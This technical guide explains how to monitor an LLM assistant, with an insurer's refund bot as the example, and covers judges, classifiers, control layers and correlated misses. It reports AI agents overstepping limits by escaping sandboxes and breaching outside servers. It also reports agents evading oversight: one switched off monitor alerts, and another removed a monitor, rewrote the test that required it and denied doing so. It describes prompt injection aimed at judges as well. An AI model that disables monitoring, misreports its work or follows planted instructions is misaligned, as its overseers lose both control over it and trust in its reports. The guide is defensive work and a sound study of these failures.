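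The design saves computing resources by running both agents on one copy of Bielik 2.3, a Polish model with 11 billion weights compressed to 4 bits each. The agents differ only in their instructions and conversation history, so the validator shares the generator's blind spots. A planted instruction can reach the validator, because its listed inputs include the user's question and the retrieved passages. Podpora and colleagues nonetheless argue that neither affects the validator, since it only analyses output. They also leave security instructions out of the generator's prompt to keep it helpful, which gives up a layer of protection that takes little effort to add.

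The team acknowledges that it reports no miss rate, false alarm rate or measurement of added delay. Its paper is a useful example of how to design such a validator, but it doesn't show how many attacks the validator stops.

### Turning a rule into a rubric

Written policies are usually too vague for a judge to apply consistently. Suppose the insurer's handbook says, "Do not tell customers that we will pay a claim before an assessor has approved it." A judge asked only whether a reply complies has to guess what counts as telling. A rubric breaks the rule into questions with defined answers:

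1. Code checks the case record for an assessor's approval. If there is one, the rule doesn't apply.
2. The judge quotes every sentence in the reply about whether the insurer will pay. If there are none, the reply passes.
3. For each quotation, the judge decides whether a customer would take payment as certain. "Your suitcase is covered" counts as certain. "We can pay for lost luggage once an assessor approves the claim" does not.
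4. The judge answers "fail" if any sentence counts as certain, "unclear" if a sentence allows both readings, and "pass" otherwise.

The judge writes the quotations before the verdict because an LLM generates text in order, so evidence written after "pass" cannot influence the verdict and may only justify it. Code can then check that each quotation appears word for word in the reply, which catches invented quotations. Quotations take longer to write than a one-word verdict, so the insurer may want them only for replies that the small model has flagged.

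By contrast, *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) includes a prompt that defines groundedness in two sentences and asks for a score from 1 to 5. The prompt doesn't explain what separates a 3 from a 4, and the insurer's staff couldn't tell from a 3 which sentence to correct. More specific questions can also improve accuracy. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports that on RAGTruth, a question written for faithfulness raised the AUC of the decision model Jev from 78.8% to 88.0%, though the wording made little difference on two other grounding benchmarks.

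A rubric must also specify how exact a match has to be. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), a Llama 3.3 judge often rejected claims for containing rounded numbers until the team changed the prompt to allow minor rounding. Code can also be too strict. GauntletScore's rule for comparing numbers in a claim with numbers in the source rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones. Each figure is just under 0.5% of its group, so the rule was about as likely to reject a supported claim as an unsupported one. Comparing two fields in a billing record is safer than comparing numbers found in sentences.

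Some rules remain disputed however carefully someone words them. Suppose the handbook forbids pressing customers to accept a settlement, and the assistant writes, "This offer is open until Friday." One reviewer sees pressure and another sees a helpful fact. To find such rules, the insurer can have two members of staff label the same 100 replies without consulting each other. If each passes 90 and they agree on 86, the agreement looks good. But two people who passed 90% at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa, which removes chance agreement, is therefore

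(0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *DocScope* (2026) has a real example, from a test of whether marked regions of a page supported an answer. The rate of majority agreement was 89%, but a similar chance-corrected measure was only 0.53.

Reviewers should discuss the replies they disagree on. Often one of them has overlooked something, or an extra example in the rubric resolves the disagreement. If they still disagree, the manager responsible for the rule should decide, and the decision should go into the rubric with its reason. Until then, the judge should answer "unclear" and leave the case to staff. Treating a majority vote as fact would count the judge as wrong whenever its answer matched a reasonable minority view.

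### Measuring the judge's errors

Judges have biases that a single accuracy figure doesn't reveal. A judge may favour text generated by the same model or a related one, prefer long answers, or give different verdicts depending on where the relevant passage appears. It may also be swayed by text in the answer that addresses it directly. The insurer can test for these problems on staff-labelled replies. The table gives illustrative results for 100 replies that contain an unsupported claim.

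| Version of the 100 replies | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|
| Original | 12 |
| Original, judged again | 13 |
| With extra sentences that the documents support | 19 |
| With the relevant passage moved to the middle of the documents | 24 |
| With a sentence addressed to the judge | 31 |

The second run shows how much verdicts vary by chance, so a change of one reply is not evidence of bias. The increase with extra sentences suggests a preference for length, and the increase after moving the passage suggests a position effect. If a judge picks the better of two drafts, engineers can test for position effects by swapping the drafts and counting how often it picks the same slot. They should also run all the tests on correct replies, because padding or moving passages might cause more false alarms too.

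Testing whether a judge favours related models requires answers from several generators. The judge may pass more answers from its own family because those answers are better, so the engineers should compare how often it passes answers that people have labelled unsupported. If it passes 24 of 100 such answers from its own family and 14 of 100 from others, the 10-point gap could still be due to chance, so the insurer would need several hundred from each group. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation* describes a cheaper precaution, which is to add a second judge from another family. At least one of its two judges did not label 16% of the generated claims true. A second judge helps less if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

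Once someone has manipulated the generator, the most serious problem is text that sways the judge, because the judge reads what the generator writes. Burton and colleagues found that attack text in a model's response could make a judge output its model family instead of a verdict. Software can catch that failure by treating anything other than a permitted verdict as a fail. The last row of the table matters because this check misses a correctly formatted "pass" given for the wrong reason.

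The labels used to test a judge must come from people. One of Chen and colleagues' LLM judges had an F1 of 93% when scored against labels written by an LLM, but only 69% against human labels. The sample also has to be large enough. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports 93.1% agreement between a judge and human annotators, but it used only 30 examples, so the margin of error is roughly ten points either way. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) used 320 private test cases to choose judge models and their prompts. It is sensible to test the model and prompt together because a prompt that suits one model may make another too strict.

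The labelled sample also shows whether the judge's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the claims it scores near 0.9 do have support. Engineers sort the claims into bands by score and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |s_b − p_b|

where n_b is the number of claims in band b, n the total, s_b the share with support and p_b the average score. If 100 claims average 0.9 and only 80 have support, that band is off by 0.1. On grounding benchmarks, *Just Ask Jev* gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.066 to 0.116 for a general question. The insurer therefore shouldn't read a score of 0.9 as a 10% risk. It should choose the threshold from its own labelled replies and repeat the measurement whenever it changes the judge, the prompt or the generator.

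### After a low score

When a draft fails, the insurer can block it, have the generator write a new one, show it with a warning, or send the case to a person.

Regenerating suits the draft about the £84 refund. The software returns the unsupported claim to the generator with an instruction to remove it or find a source, and the other three claims can stay. The new draft needs a full check because a repair can remove correct content or introduce another error. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measures both grounding and how much of the original answer is kept. Code could instead delete the sentence about three working days, but deletion is risky when the failed sentence contains a condition or an exception.

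The system should allow few retries. If the generator keeps making up an arrival date and the judge misses 20% of such drafts, the chance that one gets through within three attempts is 1 − 0.8³ = 49%, assuming independent misses. The insurer's limit of one retry lowers that to 36%, still well above the 20% for a single draft. A compromised generator may use each retry to find wording that passes, so the feedback should include the failed claim but not the judge's score or reasoning.

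A warning such as "We couldn't confirm this in your policy" is acceptable when a minor claim, such as the phone line's busiest hours, is missing from the source text. It is a poor choice for claims about cover or refunds, because customers may rely on them despite the warning and can't easily check them. The system should block the answer when a draft contradicts the policy wording on cover and the retry also fails, or when the judge finds signs of prompt injection. It should then send the customer a fixed message explaining how to reach someone.

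Staff should review the unclear cases and those where a mistake would be serious, but they can't review every reply that scores low. Suppose 2,000 replies a week mention cover or money, 200 of them contain an unsupported claim, and the judge misses 20% of those and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It will flag 160 bad replies and 360 good ones. At three minutes each, reviewing them will take 26 hours, and over two thirds of that time will go to good replies. *RAGScope* (2026) distinguishes two ways of using such a score. People can review only the high-risk answers, or the system can automatically accept only the low-risk ones. The insurer can use the first, more lenient option for general questions and the second, stricter one for replies about claims.

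When a reply fails, the software should also suspend any action that the generator proposed with it. Otherwise, the insurer could pay a refund even though the judge rejected the explanation of it. The software should hold the refund call until the reply passes, even if the rule layer has already approved the payment.

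## Deciding what a monitor reads and who can switch it off

Before the insurer's payment software releases a refund, a monitor must check whether the customer asked for it. The refund call contains only a policy number, an amount and an account. If the monitor also reads the conversation, it can tell whether the customer wanted a refund or a copy of her receipt. If it reads the generator's explanation too, it can learn why the money is going to a new account. Such context can help, as when Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier caught harm that the reply alone did not reveal.

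A generator that has followed an instruction planted in the travel agent's email may give a fluent but false explanation that the customer has changed banks. The generator's explanations help a monitor understand honest actions, but they can also lead it to approve dishonest ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have published different approaches to this problem for coding agents.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

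Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It originally asked for permission before such steps, but users accepted 93% of the requests, and many had stopped paying close attention. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described replacing the human approver with a classifier. The agent can search and read files without approval. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the programmer can review those changes through version control. The classifier checks all other actions before they run, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of further agents.

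The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software strips out the agent's explanations, so a claim that the user implicitly approved a step cannot influence the classifier. It also strips out the results of earlier tool calls, where strangers may have planted text. If a file contains an instruction to send stored passwords to a web address, the classifier never reads the file but can still block the agent's call, because the user did not ask for anything like it.

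The drawback is that the classifier often cannot trace where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. The same problem arises with an account number in a refund call. The insurer's rule layer can resolve it by checking the billing record, but a general coding tool has no such record for most commands.

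Anthropic also tried letting the classifier read the agent's messages and the tool results, but it then did worse on a test set of overeager actions, which are steps the agent takes to help that go beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. The classifier had the lowest miss rate when it read only tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

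The classifier is a two-stage cascade. The first stage outputs yes or no in a single token and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same text and reasons before deciding.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
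| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

As in any cascade, the second stage reduces false alarms, here from about 850 to about 40, but increases misses. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday accidents, but also the least precise. It is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Someone who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Hiding the agent's explanations therefore removes only one source of misplaced trust, because a loosely worded request can be another. At the insurer, "please sort out my refund" does not authorise a payment to a new account.

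Hiding the tool results from the classifier protects it, but the agent still has to read them. So a separate detector scans each result first and adds a warning if the text looks like an injection. An attacker has to get past this detector and then steer the agent into a call that the classifier, which never receives the planted text, will judge safe and wanted.

### The comparison with human approval

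In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that formed part of the case for the change. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing harmful ran.

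The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由* (2026) gives enough of the counts to work out the rest by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring a tester's approval on top of auto mode would have stopped only six more commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Willison points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

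The experiment probably understates what a careful reviewer can do. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, whereas someone guarding an employer's database may read more closely. But the planted commands were plainly dangerous. Overeager actions are harder to spot because they resemble the assigned task, and auto mode missed 17% of those in the earlier test. The study is good evidence against asking people to approve a long stream of mostly harmless requests, but much weaker evidence about how well a trained employee would review five doubtful refunds a day.

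Anthropic also had a model score real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. According to ITmedia, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic still recommends human review before high-risk steps such as changes to production systems.

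### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI has a comparable gate for Codex, its coding agent. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate reviewer agent that approves or denies any action that would cross the sandbox boundary. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

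Trajectory Labs tested both products, according to Help Net Security. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% in full-access mode. The test left out some of the companies' other safeguards and partly measured the underlying models, so it doesn't show that the auto-mode classifier alone stopped every attempt against Claude.

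OpenAI's larger system watches agents while they work and looks for misbehaviour after each step or group of steps. It reads far more than auto mode's classifier does. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, sets out four layers, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains what each of them does:

- Layer 0 uses activation probes, tuned to catch as much as possible at the price of false alarms. OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear, in case they have missed something. Its most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training by reward) and internal Codex traffic skip this layer and go straight to the next.
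- Layer 1 is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, its reasoning and its tool use, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. For those training runs and Codex traffic, it checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the full history and run code in isolation to examine evidence. One version looks for security incidents that need intervention, another for behaviour worth studying.
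- Layer 3, for sensitive work, compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation, and then decides whether to alert a person.

Where OpenAI has turned on paging, high-priority alerts typically reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes. Some critical alerts also pause the affected work automatically.

OpenAI tested the system on recordings of its worst incident. In July 2026, agents in one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped from their isolated environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) points out that OpenAI ran the reconstruction itself and that no one has independently validated it. OpenAI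 also knew what had happened when it improved the monitors, so the replay is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar attack.

A live case from September is better evidence. A model in a training run found a way to reach the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning while it strengthened the isolation. One success doesn't show how often the monitors miss incidents, because the ones they missed would not be on the list.

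### Choosing the inputs

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can catch bad intentions that the agent's actions don't reveal. For example, a model may write that it intends to cheat on a test, then make tool calls that look harmless on their own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses this example to explain why the company measures how well monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A monitor that reads only actions, like auto mode's classifier, cannot catch a bad intention until it leads to a call that breaks a rule.

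A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 in which a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. This is a single incident, but the large gap is consistent with Anthropic's finding that extra text made its own classifier worse.

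The reasoning may also become less useful to a monitor over time. If training penalizes a model when its reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to hide the misconduct rather than stop. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample. It also says models such as GPT-6 Astra have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. The insurer could create a similar problem if it fine-tuned its generator to avoid the judge's rejections, because the generator might learn which phrasings the judge accepts.

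Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with simulated attacks, and the results suggest a way to resolve this conflict. Anthropic responded to Apollo's first results mainly by giving the classifier more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public and what rules applied to its data. On new attacks that Anthropic could not inspect, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. ITmedia adds that the classifier now missed about 2% of the attacks it had previously caught, and that these artificial attacks do not measure the miss rate on real traffic. Still, the extra context helped. Unlike the earlier, harmful context, it described the environment and did not come from the agent's account of it. An agent can alter some of these facts, so the best sources are records it cannot write to.

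For the insurer, what a monitor should read depends on what its verdict can do. A gate that releases money should read as little as possible of what the generator writes. A reviewer that looks for signs of trouble can read everything, provided it can only add blocks, so that nothing the generator writes can cause it to lift one. Together, the two monitors cannot miss more bad refunds than the gate alone would. At worst, their false alarm rates add up. If the gate wrongly stops 0.4% of good refunds and the reviewer 1%, staff have to check at most 1.4% of them, or about six a week at an illustrative volume of 400 refunds.

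| Monitor | Reads | Does not read |
|---|---|---|
| Guard classifier for injection | One email or document at a time | The generator's comments on it |
| Judge of groundedness | Claims from the draft, with passages that the search software fetches | The generator's reasoning about its own draft |
| Refund gate | The proposed call, the customer's messages and the billing record | The generator's explanation and the attached email |
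| Reviewer of the whole conversation | Everything, including the generator's reasoning where the supplier provides it | No exclusions, but it can only add a block |

The judge has to read the generator's text, so it remains easier to manipulate than the refund gate. The gate should fetch the billing record itself, because a compromised generator could change the account number before passing the record on.

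Auto mode, like the dual-LLM pattern, treats the user's word as authorisation. An insurer would need to change that part of the design, because a customer's messages show only what she wants, while the billing record shows what the insurer owes her.

### The monitoring incidents of October 2026

None of these choices helps if the generator can disable the monitor. On 3 October 2026, a coding agent at OpenAI switched off the alerts from a monitor that detects misbehaving models. On 6 October, another agent removed such a monitor from a program it was updating. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguard and then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it.

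*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) stresses that both agents were doing ordinary engineering work and were not attacking anything. In the first case, a researcher had told the agent not to post messages while it searched a staff chat channel. The agent eventually applied this rule to the monitor's safety alerts too, so the monitor kept recording its findings but nobody received them.

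The second agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, had to copy part of a program's design from a reference version. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* explains that the reference version had no monitor. The agent removed the monitor from the program and replaced the test that required it with one that required it to be absent. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said no.

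OpenAI discovered both changes on the day they happened, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI listed no affected outside parties. But neither case reached the top severity level, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and neither run stopped automatically.

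Delegation made the second case worse. Another agent had warned Astra never to disable the monitor, but Astra weakened this to "as appropriate" when it handed the job to a subagent, and both agents then read the weaker wording as permission. Inside a subagent, the parent's instruction replaces the user's message, so whatever the parent asks for looks authorised. In auto mode, Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the task when the parent delegates it, while the user's actual request is still visible, and checks the subagent's actions again when the results come back.

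OpenAI also disclosed several cases in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off, though the agent itself was still monitored. SMARTmania reports that this is harder with Codex, because its monitoring runs in the service that handles requests to the model, out of the agent's reach. Evaluations are easier to leave unmonitored, since OpenAI does not require monitoring for weaker models.

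OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet. The models may not understand why monitoring matters, or they may have some tendency to evade it, and the company is building tests to distinguish the two. Operators do not have to wait for the answer, because an agent without permission to change a monitor cannot remove it, whatever the agent's intentions.

Companies outside AI laboratories face this risk too. The insurer's assistant may have no access to its judge's settings, but the engineers who maintain the assistant probably use a coding agent, and that agent may have access to everything. If the agent is told to "make the refund code match the new template" and the template has no refund gate, it could remove the insurer's.

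### A sound verdict and a verdict that reaches someone

The monitor in the first October case was running and was not fooled, but the findings it recorded did not reach anyone. A test of its accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

Stopping a bad action takes three things. The monitor has to receive the action, give the right verdict and get that verdict to a person or program that can act in time. If c is the share of bad actions that the monitor receives, d the share of those that it catches, and r the share of catches that reach someone in time, then

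share stopped = c × d × r

OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors for the evaluations involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tested the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, and that an agent could postpone its own monitoring indefinitely. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults. By 18 November, it said that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

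Anthropic has had similar gaps. In March, a METR researcher found a fault that left calls to subagents unreviewed, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. Anthropic also reviews only a 0.2% sample of some of its internal traffic, so most of those transcripts go unreviewed however good the monitor is. That traffic included several unauthorised actions by Anthropic's models during cybersecurity evaluations.

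Alerts reach people less reliably than the 15-minute figure suggests. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's alerts to human responders work only during office hours, except for its most advanced training, and are off for internal Codex traffic. METR found that human review at Anthropic lagged by days. One of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July, and the company discovered it on 28 September.

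As an illustration, suppose the insurer's refund monitor can only send alerts, which are useless once the money has been paid out. The monitor receives 90% of bad refunds and catches 90% of those. If bad refunds arrive evenly through the week and someone reads the alerts for 40 of its 168 hours, about 24% of the alerts are read in time, and the insurer stops 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.24 = 19% of bad refunds. Raising the catch rate to 99% increases that to only 21%, while keeping the original monitor and having someone on call at all hours increases it to 81%. In this example, the insurer could gain more from a night rota, or from a gate that holds payments until morning, than from months of comparing classifiers.

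monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that outside evaluators test coverage separately from the monitor's ability to detect misbehaviour. They treat whether the monitors deserve trust as a further claim to test. Keeping these apart prevents a good detection score from hiding a gap elsewhere.

### A checklist for the insurer

1. The generator cannot write to the monitor's settings. These include the threshold, the judge's instructions, the list of people who receive alerts and the tests that confirm the monitor is present. They belong under separate credentials, and a named member of staff approves every change. The rule also applies to coding agents that maintain the assistant. OpenAI's first remedy was to give Auto-review specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring, but Zorz notes that the reviewer was already supposed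 to stop agents from circumventing security measures. Better instructions are worth having. A missing permission is more reliable, because no interpretation of a task can supply it.

2. The payment software blocks the refund when the monitor is silent. In an alert-only design, a broken monitor looks exactly like a quiet day. The payment software should instead require a fresh approval that names the policy, the amount and the account, and refuse to pay without one. If the generator changes the account after approval, the approval no longer matches. The cost is some delay. If the monitor is unavailable 0.5% of the time, about two of 400 refunds a week will have to wait.

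3. The monitoring covers everything the agent launches. A subagent, a scheduled job or a new copy of the assistant should be unable to start without a monitor, and should not be able to reach the payment system by any other route. OpenAI is building a similar rule, under which each category of work needs a documented case that its monitoring is adequate, and the system terminates work that falls short. The insurer can look for gaps by comparing two counts. If the bank's records show 412 refunds last week and the monitor's log shows 405 checks, seven payments went around the gate.

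4. The logs are separate from the generator. The gate, not the assistant, should write down each proposed call, what the monitor read, the verdict and whether the alert arrived. It should store these under an account that can add records but cannot change or delete them. Investigators then don't have to rely on the agent's own story, which in the Astra case was false. The logs will contain customers' details, so the insurer should mask them and limit who can read them.

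5. A named person responds. The insurer should decide who gets the alert, who takes over if that person does not answer within, say, ten minutes, and which of them may suspend all refunds. It cannot assume that its supplier will do this. NDTV Profit reports that when OpenAI monitors outside customers' use of its most capable models, it does not routinely send flagged cases to its own human reviewers. Where the product supports it, the system can pause the conversation, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. If nobody at the insurer has set up that connection, the alert has nowhere to go.

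The last item is easy to test. Once a month, at an unannounced hour, the engineers can submit a fake refund that the gate should reject and time how long the person on duty takes to call back. At least one test should fall on a Friday night, because an alert sent at 11 p.m. on a Friday to someone who starts work at 9 a.m. on Monday will go unanswered for 58 hours.

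## Measuring whether the layers fail together

Suppose the insurer tests its judge and its guard classifier separately and finds that each misses 10% of bad refund requests. The share that gets past both could be anything from zero to 10%, depending on how much their misses overlap. Multiplying the two rates gives 1%, which is correct only if the misses are independent.

### The joint miss rate

Give every bad request two numbers. M₁ is 1 if the first monitor misses the request and 0 if it catches it, and M₂ does the same for the second monitor. The average of M₁ over all bad requests is the first miss rate, p₁, and the average of M₂ is p₂. The product M₁M₂ equals 1 only when both monitors miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance:

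joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + Cov(M₁, M₂)

A covariance equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Therefore

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The square root converts the error correlation, ρ, into a share of cases. Multiplying the miss rates leaves out the second term, so the result is correct only if ρ = 0.

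For two monitors that each miss 10%, the square-root term is 0.09. A correlation of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.4 raises it to 4.6%. At a given correlation, multiplying the miss rates underestimates the joint rate by a larger factor as the monitors improve. If each misses only 1%, multiplying gives 0.01%, but with a correlation of 0.4 the joint rate is about 0.41%, roughly 40 times as high.

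When the miss rates differ, ρ cannot reach 1. A monitor that misses 5% and one that misses 20% have a correlation of at most 0.46, even if the weaker one misses everything the stronger one misses. An engineer comparing several pairs should therefore look at the joint miss rate as well as ρ.

The formula applies when both monitors read the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, warn that in a real deployment an earlier layer may change what a later one reads. The insurer's masking service does this when it replaces a name with a placeholder, so the engineers should test the judge on masked text.

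### Rules and judges on the same actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) measured how often monitors all missed actions they should have blocked. It used 1,119 labelled actions by AI agents, such as commands that delete data or expose passwords. The correct verdict was "block" for 560 of them. The monitors were a rule layer of 174 text patterns and four LLM judges, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. The judges saw each proposed action without the agent's explanation, because the study assumed the agent was already compromised. No attacker adapted to the monitors, so the results don't cover deliberate attacks on them.

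| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if ρ = 0 | Measured joint miss rate | ρ, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 0.43 |
| Rule layer and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | −0.02 |

The two judges together let through almost five times as many bad actions as they would if their errors were independent. Replacing one of them with the rule layer, which is less accurate on its own, cuts the joint misses from 29 to 7.

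Yang converts such results into multiplication-equivalent layers, the number of independent layers that would let through the same share of bad cases. Each of these imaginary layers has the geometric mean of the real miss rates, g = √(p₁p₂). Since n independent layers let through gⁿ, the equivalent number is

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For the two judges, g = 0.105 and n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3. For the rule layer and the judge, g = 0.119 and n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) ≈ 2.1. Two independent layers would give n = 2. Two layers whose misses overlap completely would give n = 1 if their miss rates were equal, and slightly more if they were not (1.06 for this rule layer and judge). The second judge therefore added about a third of an independent layer, while the rule layer added a full one.

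Seven joint misses are too few to prove independence. The 95% interval around the 1.3% joint miss rate is about 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be nearly twice what we would expect from multiplying the layers' individual miss rates. Yang also ran a formal test of independence, but the pairs that included the rule layer did not pass it. Yang concludes only that the study detected no correlation.

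The result for rules also may not hold everywhere. The rules and the test cases both come from Yang's project, which had tuned the rules on one of the three sets of cases and patched them after failures on another. On 558 risky scripts collected by a different team, every monitor missed most cases, and for pairs that included the rule layer, the misses were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

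Using judges from different companies did little to reduce the overlap. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and its pairs with the other four judges each counted as 1.3 to 1.4 layers, about the same as pairs from a single company. A judge from a different supplier than the generator still guards against a shared backdoor, but the insurer shouldn't multiply two judges' miss rates just because different companies made them.

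### Counting "send to review"

In the figures so far, a verdict of "send to review" counts as a catch. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave that verdict on 47 of the 560 bad actions, far more often than any other monitor. Counted this way, it missed 8 actions (1.4%) and was by far the most accurate judge. If reviews count as misses instead, it missed 55 (9.8%), slightly fewer than the 61 that Claude Opus missed.

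Whether to count referrals to a person as catches affected five of Yang's conclusions, and counting them favoured GPT-5.5 each time. For instance, GPT-5.5 seemed to catch 21 actions that the other three judges all missed, but 8 of those were only referrals. Its errors also seemed less correlated with the other judges' errors, because the actions it referred were not counted as misses.

Neither way of counting is right for every deployment. The insurer's payment software holds a refund until staff decide, so a referral stops the money at first, but a tired reviewer may then approve it. If staff correctly reject 70% of the bad refunds they review (an illustrative figure), a monitor with GPT-5.5's verdicts would let through its 8 misses plus 30% of the 47 referrals, about 22 of 560, or 3.9%. An operator that hasn't measured how often its reviewers reject bad refunds should report the results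 under both ways of counting.

### Rules on unfamiliar cases

The rule layer's 13.4% miss rate is an average over three sets of cases. It missed about 6% of bad actions on two of the sets. On the third, which covers subjects the rules were not written for, such as cloud accounts and software supply chains, it missed 46 of 87 (52.9%).

Independence helps little at that miss rate, because the rule layer still lets through about half of what its partner misses. The count of equivalent layers doesn't show this weakness because it adjusts for each layer's own miss rate. Two independent monitors that each miss half of all attacks count as exactly 2 layers, yet together they still miss 25%. If the insurer starts selling pet cover and its rules mention only travel policies, a good result from last year's test doesn't apply to refunds for vets' bills.

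Adding rules doesn't necessarily catch more of what the judges miss. Yang tested an extra pack of rules for cloud systems, which cut the rule layer's miss rate by about a fifth but caught nothing that any panel of three judges had missed, because the additional cases it caught were easy for the judges. By contrast, under the stricter count, adding the original rule layer to each of the four possible three-judge panels caught 86 of the panels' misses in total, while adding the remaining judge caught 22. An operator should therefore compare possible improvements by how many of the current system's misses each would catch.

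### Judges that make the same mistakes

Some operators ask several judges and take a majority vote. A common way to value such a panel is the number of effective votes, meaning how many independent judges would give an equally reliable average. For k judges with an average error correlation of ρ̄, it is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ̄)

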